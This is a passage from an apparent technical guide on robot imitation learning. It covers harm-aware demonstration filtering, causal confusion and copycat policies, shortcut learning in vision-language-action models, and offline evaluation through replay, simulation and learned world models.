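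1. Measure force during the demonstrations. A force sensor at the wrist is best, but the electric current in the joints may do: Chen and colleagues' policy worked nearly as well with joint currents as with a touch sensor. Subtract the reading at the start of each recording, so that the weight of the gripper doesn't count as contact. Keep the signal at its full rate. *Facet-0* (2026) describes a dataset that uses 15 steps per second for training but also retains faster force readings. At 15 steps per second, samples are 67 milliseconds apart, and a sharp knock can fall between two of them.

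2. Give the demonstrators force feedback or a live display, and record which demonstrations had it. If peak forces fall when the feedback comes on, the earlier recordings need a closer look.

3. Label harm separately from success, with thresholds set in advance and preferably by someone other than the demonstrator. The thresholds should reflect the object and the stage of the task. An Ethernet plug needs a sustained push to get past its latch, so a high force there may be normal, while the same force at the rim of the socket may mean that the plug is jammed. Also mark moments when the arm passed through a space where a person could be, which a force sensor won't register.

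4. Sort the harmful recordings by demonstrator and by stage of the task, to separate slips from habits. List the different styles too, along with any background, lighting or object that appears mostly with one of them.

5. Decide what to remove and what to replace. For a slip, cut the damaging moment and whatever caused it, and keep the recovery. For a habit, drop the episodes and record gentle replacements covering the same part of the task. For conflicting styles, keep the one that still works when conditions change, such as the weight of an object.

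6. Retrain on the filtered data, and train a second policy after removing the same number of demonstrations at random. Without that comparison, the effect of removing harmful data is hard to separate from the effect of having less data. If force is now one of the policy's inputs, check that the policy responds to it. As *FACTR* (2025) explains, a policy can overfit to the images and disregard the force readings.

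7. Measure safe completion again for the original policy and both retrained ones, and count the harm done in failed rollouts. Start some rollouts from staged slips, such as a gripper that has just missed the handle, to find out whether filtering has cost the policy its recoveries. With 30 rollouts per policy, a rise in safe completion from 35% to 65% would probably be real, but a rise from 35% to 50% could easily be luck.

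## Testing whether the policy responds to the right cues

An evaluator who audits the recordings can find that horizontal pulls mostly happened in front of a white background, as in the Bookshelf test. But to learn whether the trained policy responds to the background, the evaluator has to change the background and watch what the policy does, because a policy that ignores it may predict the recorded actions as well as one that responds to it.

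### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the first car doesn't brake because the light is off, and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

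Extra information made the first policy worse because it added a cue that predicts braking but doesn't cause it. De Haan and colleagues tested this effect in several simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In Pong, they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen. The policy trained with this number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but played worse.

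They also cite a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that didn't. The policy with the history had lower error on recorded driving, but it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other policy, and people had to intervene more than twice as often. The collision counts varied widely, and the crashes were simulated. Still, the experiment provides evidence about crashes as well as failed tasks.

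In causal inference, an intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of waiting for that value to occur. Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time. In the recordings, $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is close to 1. If someone switches the light on by hand, the driver ignores it, so $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is still 0.1. A policy that relies on the light behaves as if the two probabilities were equal.

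De Haan and colleagues used interventions to repair policies. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it could act using any subset. Each subset gave a different version of the policy. They then searched for the best subset, either by asking the demonstrator what to do where the versions disagreed, or by running the versions and keeping the one with the highest reward. The second approach lets policies that rely on the wrong cues act, so a developer should use a simulator and penalize harm in the reward.

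### Copying the previous action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many reported cases of causal confusion to a single cue, the demonstrator's previous action. People usually keep doing what they were doing a fraction of a second earlier, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. A policy that receives several recent images can infer the previous action from the differences between them.

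Suppose a car is already moving when a ten-step recording starts. A pedestrian steps out at step 8, and the driver brakes from then on. A "copycat" policy repeats the previous action.

| | Steps 1–7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | go | brake | brake | brake |
| Copycat's predictions on the recording | go | go | brake | brake |
| Copycat in control of the car | go | go | go | go |

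On the recording, the copycat matches the driver at nine of ten steps, a score of 90%. It gets steps 9 and 10 right only because the driver has already braked. When it controls the car, it repeats its own last action, so it never brakes. Longer recordings can raise the score further. If the driver changes action once in ten seconds, at 50 steps per second, the copycat scores 99.8%. An evaluator can expose the problem by separately scoring the steps where the demonstrator changes action, since the copycat gets 0% of those right.

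Wen and colleagues tested whether policies copied their past actions in six simulated movement tasks. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the demonstrator's runs and then on the policy's. The policy's actions were easier to predict in every task. The squared prediction error for the policy was about a third of that for the demonstrator with a simulated cheetah, and about 1/38 with a simulated humanoid. Policies with more predictable actions also tended to perform worse. One two-legged robot fell because its knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some cheetahs never started moving. Predictable actions are only a warning sign of copying, because a policy's actions may also be predictable if it moves more smoothly than its demonstrator.

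A policy can learn to copy its earlier actions from a speed reading alone, without a history of images, as Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped at the next step, so the policy learns to apply no throttle at zero speed, and the car then waits at a green light. They call this the inertia problem, and they counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions, training on 10 hours of driving gave better results than training on 100.

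As a partial remedy, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual evidence such as a clear road ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reduced the problem further by training the network to predict whether the car should stop or go, though some cars still failed to start moving at traffic lights.

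A car that keeps going when it should stop can kill someone, whereas staying stopped usually only makes it fail its task. Codevilla and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in their random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. An evaluator therefore has to test the exact policy that will run, because another policy from the same data and code may fail more dangerously. Nobody has published evidence that copying or inertia caused the red-light incidents involving Tesla's cars.

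### Is this just distribution shift?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that causality is the wrong explanation. Strictly speaking, a confounder is a hidden variable that influences both the cue and the action. Spencer and colleagues found no such variable in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, because the policy could observe everything relevant. Behavior cloning would learn the right response if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a network flexible enough to fit it. In the ten-step example, step 8 shows a moving car, a pedestrian and a driver who brakes, and enough steps like it would teach the policy to brake.

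On this view, copying the previous action begins as an ordinary prediction error, concentrated in the few steps where that action is misleading. Feedback then makes the error worse, because the policy's wrong action becomes part of its next input. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain behavior cloning did nearly as well as the demonstrator on most of seven standard control tasks. They concluded that the tasks were too easy to show how errors compound in practice.

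Their advice depends on what the demonstrations cover. If the network can represent the demonstrator's behavior exactly, the developer should collect more data. If it can't, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every situation the policy will reach, a simulator can help. The developer runs the policy there and weights each recorded example by

$$w(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrator}}(s)}$$

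where $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them reaches situation $s$. If the policy meets a pedestrian while moving ten times as often as the demonstrator did, those examples count ten times as much. With accurate weights, the bound on extra cost grows in proportion to the task length instead of its square. If the policy reaches situations that the demonstrator never visited, there are no examples to weight, and someone has to ask the demonstrator what to do there.

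De Haan and colleagues would instead use intervention to find the misleading cue, then make the policy ignore it. Feedback seems to explain copying at least as well as their account does, since the policy's own actions produce the misleading cue. The feedback explanation is less convincing when the cue is a kitchen's appearance. If every recording from one kitchen shows the same task, a policy can go wrong on its first image, before any feedback. This is still distribution shift, but reweighting can't fix it because no recording shows that kitchen with a different task. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a cause the robot can't observe would remain a problem even with unlimited data. For example, a demonstrator might stop because of a sound that a robot without a microphone can't detect.

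*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* by Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describes a case where more data of the same kind doesn't help. The researchers added a small network that learns to correct a large policy from an operator's takeovers. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it then has to learn to imitate the operator from scratch. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding the correction raised the success rate to 95%, but when the small network also received the large policy's action, the rate was only 40%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out.

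### Why large datasets still teach shortcuts

Researchers who study robot foundation models usually call this problem shortcut learning. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for its source in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They measured how varied each laboratory's dataset $D$ was with

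$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim D}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are numerical descriptions of the first images of two randomly chosen recordings, and $t$ sets how similar two images must be to count as close. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and rises as they become less similar. A second measure, disparity, applies the same idea to pairs of images from different datasets. The robot datasets were much less diverse than ordinary image collections, and they formed separate clusters with little overlap. Each laboratory had mostly recorded its own small set of tasks and scenes.

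Xing and colleagues show mathematically why this matters. Take two datasets that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, and assume that task and viewpoint are independent within each. In the combined data, the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$\bar{I}$ is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if it reveals everything. $C$ is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so a policy could ignore the instruction without any loss. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each dataset, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3. Sharing tasks or viewpoints between the datasets can lower $\bar{I}$ further.

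They confirmed this on simulated LIBERO tasks by pairing each group of object positions with its own range of viewpoints and then swapping the pairs. With little diversity, all three policies they tested, including π0, based their actions on the viewpoint and never succeeded on swapped pairs. Widening the viewpoint ranges or bringing them closer together reduced this reliance on viewpoint. But adding viewpoints didn't help when each task had its own, and going from 2 viewpoints to 10 in that way lowered one policy's success on new pairings to zero.

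Researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using one instruction recorded from one viewpoint and a second instruction from another. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the other task. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both viewpoints, and success rose to 75%. A developer who can make only a few new recordings should probably make ones like these, which break the link between cue and task.

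### Policies that ignore the instruction

A high success rate is weak evidence that a VLA uses its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) trained a VLA without instructions and tested it on 24 RoboCasa tasks. Because the model could usually infer the task from the scene alone, it succeeded in 44.6% of rollouts, compared with 47.8% for the version with instructions.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to ask for a different visible object. Every policy tested still mostly picked up the object that usually went with that scene. The new instruction did change the networks' intermediate calculations, so evaluators can't treat such a change as proof that the robot will follow the instruction.

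VLAs fail in different ways. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), three models, including the small open model SmolVLA, went to where the scene's original task happened, regardless of the instruction. Models in the π family responded to the instruction but went to where the requested object had been during training, even when another object was now there. If a mug has moved and someone's hand is resting in its old place, a policy like this could close the gripper on the hand.

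Other tests found links between single words and movements. In a coffee-making task described in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the word "red" had accompanied a downward movement during training and could trigger that movement even when the red object was at the top. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to direction words but barely reacted when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

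*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that current VLAs do not consistently follow instructions about how to move, including models designed to follow instructions better. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an instruction like "open it gently" to prevent a broken hinge or an injured hand.

### Training against shortcuts

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, then tested them in crossed rollouts, which paired the instruction for one task with the cue for the other. Their shortcut rate is the share of crossed rollouts in which the robot attempted the task that matched the cue. Models trained on the same data had very different shortcut rates. In LIBERO, when the viewpoints were far apart, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed rollouts and SmolVLA took it in none. But SmolVLA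 succeeded in only 10%, so a low shortcut rate doesn't mean that a policy can do the task.

Their remedy, "task scrubbing", adds a small classifier during training that learns to predict the task from the image features alone. The image-processing part of the policy is trained to make the classifier fail. This keeps changing the image features, so the instruction becomes the more reliable guide to the task.

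Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a method called DILL. They first train an encoder to produce the same description of a recording when the viewpoint, background or lighting changes. The policy then learns to predict the encoder's description of the next moments of the task and uses that prediction to choose actions.

| Test with swapped cues | Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after | Success before | Success after |
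|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, real arm, π0 | Third object in both views | 60% | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| Gerigk and colleagues, LIBERO, π0 | Task scrubbing | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Gerigk and colleagues, LIBERO, π0.5 | Task scrubbing | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Gerigk and colleagues, real robot, SmolVLA variant | Task scrubbing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Kim and colleagues, LIBERO | DILL | 73% | 5% | 0% | 58% |
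| Kim and colleagues, real robot | DILL | 47% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

The teams measured shortcuts in slightly different ways, so the rows are better for comparing before and after than for ranking methods. The effects are large, but scrubbing wasn't reliable for π0.5. The policy from one of three training runs still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. Gerigk and colleagues also chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its results on crossed pairings, which a developer can't do without knowing which cue to cross. Their real-robot result comes from one trained policy, which took no shortcuts in 40 crossed trials. By the earlier rule of $3/n$, that is compatible with a shortcut rate of up to about 7.5%.

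Kim and colleagues also compared DILL with an ordinary policy trained on the same altered images. Across new camera positions, lighting, backgrounds and image noise, that policy averaged 38.2% success and DILL averaged 69.1%, so the altered images alone don't explain the improvement. On undisturbed LIBERO tasks, however, DILL succeeded in 81.6% of rollouts and the best competitor in 95.5%, so DILL might not help someone who runs a robot in one unchanging kitchen.

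Generated images are another option, but Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that too many can make training unstable. They propose a way to choose the proportion.

Attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each input, can be misleading. Gerigk and colleagues tried penalizing attention to the image directly. Their measure of the instruction's influence rose above 90% in every model, yet π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed rollouts. A more useful internal measure is their action margin:

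$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal representation of its action on a crossed pairing, $c_{\text{task}}$ is its average representation on the original pairing with the same instruction, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is its average representation on the original pairing with the same cue. A positive margin means the action resembles the one that goes with the cue. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint gap, the margin closely tracked the shortcut rate, so it can help testers choose, without moving a robot, which policies to test first.

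### A driving test where the remedy raised collisions

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested whether a driving policy could do something new from a familiar start. They kept the first second of movement from real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo and added other destinations, so that the same history could lead to a left turn, a right turn or a lane change. They then ran each scene in a closed-loop simulator, with other cars that could react.

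| Planner | Destinations | Reached | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation | Recorded and added | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Recorded | 58.0% | 27.3% | 14.2% | 0.5% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Recorded and added | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

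The imitation planner reached far fewer destinations once the set included new ones, and in most of the extra failures the car neither arrived nor crashed. That is consistent with copying, but the test doesn't isolate copying as the cause, because the simulator also chose paths differently in the two rows. The planner predicts six paths without knowing the destination. The simulator used the most probable path in the first row and the path that ended nearest the destination in the second. Some of the added destinations may also have been harder to reach.

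Adding reinforcement learning got many more cars to their destinations, but it also increased collisions and roughly tripled the share that left the road. The collision rates don't apply to real roads, since even cars replaying the human drivers' paths collided in 17.6% of scenes, probably because they couldn't respond when the simulated traffic behaved differently from the original traffic.

### Four tests for a particular policy

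An evaluator can test whether the policy responds to the wrong cues by changing one thing at a time. As in the perturbation test, each changed rollout needs a matching unchanged one, and the same precautions apply.

| Test | Example at the microwave | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Change a cue, keep the correct action | Different wall color, lighting or camera angle | Opens the door as before |
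| Change the correct action, keep the cues | Same kitchen and starting pose, but with a dummy hand in the door gap | Stops |
| Hide or swap the history | Earlier images and speed readings from another recording | Responds to the current scene |
| Contradict the usual instruction | "Open the drawer" in a kitchen where it always opened the microwave | Opens the drawer |

If the robot's behavior changes in the first test, either the policy relies on that cue or the change has made something important harder to see. Testing two tasks, each with its own cue and with the other's, can distinguish these explanations. If the robot does the task that matches the cue instead of the one it was assigned, the policy is taking a shortcut. If it attempts the right task but does it badly, the problem may only be visibility.

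A failure in the second test is the most dangerous, because the robot carries on when it should stop. The policy may be responding to the kitchen or its own previous action instead of the hand, which is causal confusion, or the demonstrations may never have shown anyone stopping for a hand. The evaluator should check the recordings for such stops before concluding that the policy is causally confused.

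For the third test, a realistic history from another recording is better than a blank one. A blank history is easy to produce, but a policy may fail on it just because it is unfamiliar. The evaluator could combine past images of an arm in steady motion with a current image of a hand in the gap. If the policy keeps moving with that history but stops when the history shows an arm at rest, it is probably copying its past motion. A closed-loop test is also needed. The third test applies only where the current image is enough to determine the action, which is not the case during the pause at the drawer handle.

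In the fourth test, the evaluator should also move the requested object. A policy that goes to the scene's usual target is ignoring the instruction, and one that goes to the object's old location has memorized a place. Only a policy that goes to the new location is combining the instruction with the current image. Other useful tests are an empty instruction, one that names an object not in the scene, and "stop".

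For every test, the evaluator should report successes, shortcuts, other failures and harm separately.

### What to change first

If a wrong response could hurt someone, the first change should be one that doesn't depend on the policy, such as a proximity sensor that stops the arm or a lower speed limit near the door. Retraining takes time, and none of the methods above guarantees that a policy will stop for a hand.

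Next, a developer can try removing a misleading input that the policy doesn't need, as with the covered dashboard. This could mean cropping an indicator light out of the image or leaving out the previous action. Speed is harder to remove because a driving policy needs it to judge when to brake, as Codevilla and colleagues found. When a policy needs its history, Wen and colleagues remove only part of the information. They train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent that recovery. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy loses only the information about the past that doesn't help predict what comes next.

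If the cue can't be removed, the developer should record demonstrations in which cue and action vary independently. For the hand in the door gap, demonstrators should stop for different hands, in different kitchens and at different points in the movement. They should also open the door in those same kitchens when no hand is there, because otherwise the policy could learn to stop whenever it sees a new kitchen. Giving more weight to the moments when the demonstrator changes action may also help prevent the policy from just repeating the previous action.

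Training methods such as scrubbing or DILL come later because they need more expertise and can lower success on familiar tasks. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes a method for models that the developer can't retrain. While the robot runs, the method predicts actions with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. This strengthens the effect of the instruction but could also make actions faster or larger, so they need their own force and speed checks. After any of these changes, the evaluator should repeat all four tests and measure harm again, since a policy that no longer freezes may collide more often.

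### Cues nobody thought to vary

These tests can reveal that a policy relies on a wrong cue only if someone varies that cue. If every trial uses a dummy hand in the same tan glove, the policy may be stopping for tan gloves. Xing and colleagues showed that policies trained on large datasets take shortcuts, but they couldn't identify which cues those policies use. Kim and colleagues point out that DILL covers visual changes but not, for example, changes in the objects' starting layout, the wording of instructions or the demonstrator's style.

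Evaluators cannot test every combination of cues, because twenty cues with two settings each give more than a million. A policy might fail only when two unusual settings occur together, such as evening light and a wet counter. Evaluators can at least choose some combinations at random and others by judgment, and ask people who use the kitchen what changes from day to day. Whenever a rollout surprises them, they can also record its conditions and vary those conditions in the next round of tests.

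## Evaluating a policy before it moves a real robot

Offline evaluation means assessing a policy without letting it move a real robot. It is useful because running a few hundred combinations of cues on a real arm takes weeks, and the combinations most worth testing are often the ones that could break something. The methods differ mainly in how much of the world reacts to the policy's actions, and those in which more of it reacts take more effort.

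| Method | What reacts to the policy's actions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | Nothing | Minutes to an hour of computing |
| Replay of logged scenes | Nothing | The same, plus time to pick out the important moments |
| Physics simulation | Simulated objects, through programmed physics | Building each scene |
| Learned world model | Generated camera images | Training a large video model and judging its videos |

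### Prediction error on held-out demonstrations

The easiest check is to calculate the policy's prediction error on demonstrations kept out of training. Developers often use this error to choose among checkpoints, the versions of a policy that they save during training.

Judging a policy by its prediction error on held-out data is risky. In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues showed with simulated cars that two driving models with the same prediction error could drive very differently. In the 2021 robomimic study, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint.

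Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared validation error with success on a real arm, using newer models. Cowling trained four kinds of policy, including the VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5, on 12 to 200 demonstrations of dropping a ball into a basket, then tested 82 checkpoints in a total of 930 real rollouts. Within each kind of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often. But the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well, and error did not predict success among policies trained on the same demonstrations.

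When different kinds of policy were compared, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas −1 would mean that lower error always went with higher success. The diffusion policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

Part of the reversal arises because Cowling scored the policies over chunks of different lengths, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both used 50-step chunks. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from rollouts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its starting position.

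Held-out demonstrations can't expose this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still can even lower the held-out error, since it is the correct prediction in the idle frames before the demonstrator starts. When Cowling cut those frames from the diffusion policy's training data, success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

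An arm that never moves is one of the safest failures, but dangerous failures can also be missing from the recordings. If no demonstrator kept pushing against a jammed door, testing the policy on held-out frames can't show whether it would. Cowling recorded outcomes such as a failed grip but did not measure damage, so the study doesn't show whether prediction error is related to harm.

For some policies, the usual loss is a misleading measure even of prediction. Diffusion policies and many VLAs train on a loss that measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted recording. In Cowling's runs, this loss on held-out demonstrations typically rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the policies' actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Someone who receives a single "validation" number from a developer should therefore ask whether it is this loss or the action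 error.

### Replaying the moments that matter

Prediction error averaged over a whole recording mostly reflects long, easy movements. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate the error only in short stretches where precision decides the outcome, such as a grasp or an insertion. An AI agent watches each held-out video and marks these stretches. The software also blends overlapping predictions, as the robot would when running, and allows for small differences in timing.

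Across 27 vision-language-action (VLA) checkpoints in simulation, the new measure had a rank correlation with success of −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the ordinary error. The ordinary error would have selected a policy whose success rate was 42.5 percentage points below the best, while the new measure selected the best one. On a real arm, the new measure often ranked policies perfectly when the same people had recorded the training and held-out demonstrations. But each of those rankings contained only four policies, and a random ordering of four is perfect one time in 24. When different people had recorded the two sets, the results were much less consistent, and on one task both measures tended to rank worse policies above better ones.

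Huang and colleagues' choice of stretches is a problem for safety. They discard long transit movements because these rarely decide whether the task succeeds, but the arm sweeps past the glass jug or someone's face during transit. An evaluator who uses the method should mark the dangerous stretches separately, by looking for people and fragile objects near the path.

Replay can also test directly for a collision without putting anyone at risk. Suppose a log from an earlier rollout includes a hand entering the door gap. The evaluator gives the policy those frames, converts the predicted action chunk into a path for the gripper, and measures how close the path comes to the hand. If the hand is 12 centimeters away and the chunk moves the gripper 15 centimeters toward it, the policy has failed the test.

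Replay works only for the first chunk of predicted actions. After that, the arm would no longer be where the recorded images show it, so replay can reveal an immediate collision but not a slow drift into one. Cowling proposes a similar test for arms that never start, which would check whether the predicted actions move the arm within a second. Cowling has not yet compared this test with real rollouts. The collision test also needs to be compared with real rollouts, using a dummy hand.

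### Physics simulation

In a physics simulator, the policy receives a rendered image and chooses an action, the software calculates how that action affects the robot and the objects, and the next image shows the result. A simulation can therefore show compounding error, failed grasps and an arm that freezes.

The simulated scene has to resemble the real one closely. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a real scene from a two-to-five-minute video. One program recovers the room's shape and appearance, another turns photographs into three-dimensional objects, and an existing physics engine simulates contact. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time.

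They tested VLAs from the π family and a related model in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy in each scene. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. Scores on the LIBERO tasks were far less informative, because nearly every policy scored between 90% and 95% there, whether it did well or badly in the real scenes.

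To measure ranking errors, Jain and colleagues use the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

Here $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real score, $S_i$ is its simulated score and $N$ is the number of policies. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The average of these differences is 0 when the simulated order is right.

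Both measures can be perfect even when the simulated rates are far from the real ones. Suppose three policies do damage in 2%, 4% and 8% of real rollouts but in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the simulator understates the danger tenfold. The simulator would be good enough for picking the safest of the three policies but not for deciding whether that policy is safe. A correlation across a handful of policies is also imprecise. With five policies in one scene, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99, although good results in six scenes make luck a less likely explanation.

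The policy tested in the simulator also differs slightly from the one that will run on the robot. Subtle differences between rendered and real images made the policies perform worse and their rankings unreliable, so Jain and colleagues fine-tune each policy for 1,000 steps before the test, on a mixture that is 10% simulated demonstrations. This improves the rankings, but even a short round of training could add or remove a dangerous behavior. A safety evaluator should therefore run the original policy in the simulator as well and investigate any harm that only one of the two versions causes.

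*PolaRiS* scores progress through steps such as reaching, lifting and placing, so a policy can get a full score even if it knocks over a jug on the way. The study validated predictions of task progress, not damage. The small real-arm test by Balaji and colleagues comes closest to validating simulated damage. In that test, policies trained to avoid simulated damage also did less visible damage in reality, but the test compared training methods and didn't check whether a predicted damage rate was correct.

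Simulated forces are especially suspect. *PolaRiS* uses the physics engine's default contact settings and relies on users to estimate the objects' masses. Those settings and estimates may be adequate for judging whether a cup ends up on a cutting board, but force predictions are sensitive to errors in stiffness. In the spring model of ISO/TS 15066, collision force grows with the square root of stiffness, so if the simulated surface is four times too soft, the predicted force is half the real one. Before trusting simulated forces, an evaluator can press the real gripper against a force gauge at a few speeds and adjust the simulator until its forces match the gauge's readings.

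### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. The evaluator runs $N$ simulated rollouts and repeats $n$ other scenes both in simulation and on the real robot. The estimated real rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - s_i'\right)$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if simulated rollout $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ and $s_i'$ are the real and simulated results in paired scene $i$. Suppose 80% of 1,000 simulated rollouts succeed. In 40 paired scenes, the policy succeeds 65% of the time in reality and 77.5% of the time in simulation. The corrected estimate is 80 + 65 − 77.5, or 67.5%.

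Apurva Badithela and colleagues developed this approach for robot policies in 2025, including confidence intervals for the result. The approach saves the most real trials when simulated and real results agree scene by scene, because the correction then varies little.

The correction helps much less with rare harm. If 30 paired scenes produce no harm in simulation or on the real robot, the correction is zero. But the real robot may still do harm that the simulator cannot reproduce, such as snapping a worn hinge, and 30 trials could easily miss something that happens one time in twenty. Ten thousand more simulated rollouts wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show how the simulator differs from the real kitchen.

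### Learned world models

A world model here is a neural network that predicts future camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. In the evaluations that *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes, the policy receives an image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats until the video is finished. A person or another model then judges the video. Evaluators don't have to build virtual objects or program their physics. *GigaWorld-1* lists a policy's "risk profile" among the things such an evaluation should preserve, but its main measure is agreement on success rates.

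Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), the team fine-tuned Veo on robot recordings so that, given the robot's planned poses, it generates matching views from four cameras. They compared Veo's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot.

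In familiar scenes, the generated rollouts ranked the policies correctly, and predicted success rose steadily with real success, though the predicted rates were too low. The team also used an image editor to change the background or add unfamiliar objects, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that a new object to pick up would hurt performance most and extra toys on the table would hurt it least. The correlation across these changes was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06.

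These rollouts lasted eight seconds. Choromanski and colleagues found contact with small objects hard to generate, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Video also doesn't measure force, so a gripper touching a hand gently may look the same as one squeezing it painfully.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 90 matched sessions. But that world model received the first image and the policy's action sequence, so the policy was not reacting to the generated images. This is a good test of whether the model predicts the result of known actions, but weaker evidence about closed-loop use, where an error in a generated image can change what the policy does next.

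### Why generated failures are less reliable than generated successes

Most robot recordings show tasks going well, and a video model trained on them can learn to show success whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by altering successful action sequences so that they should fail, for example by making the gripper squeeze too weakly, open too early or overshoot its target.

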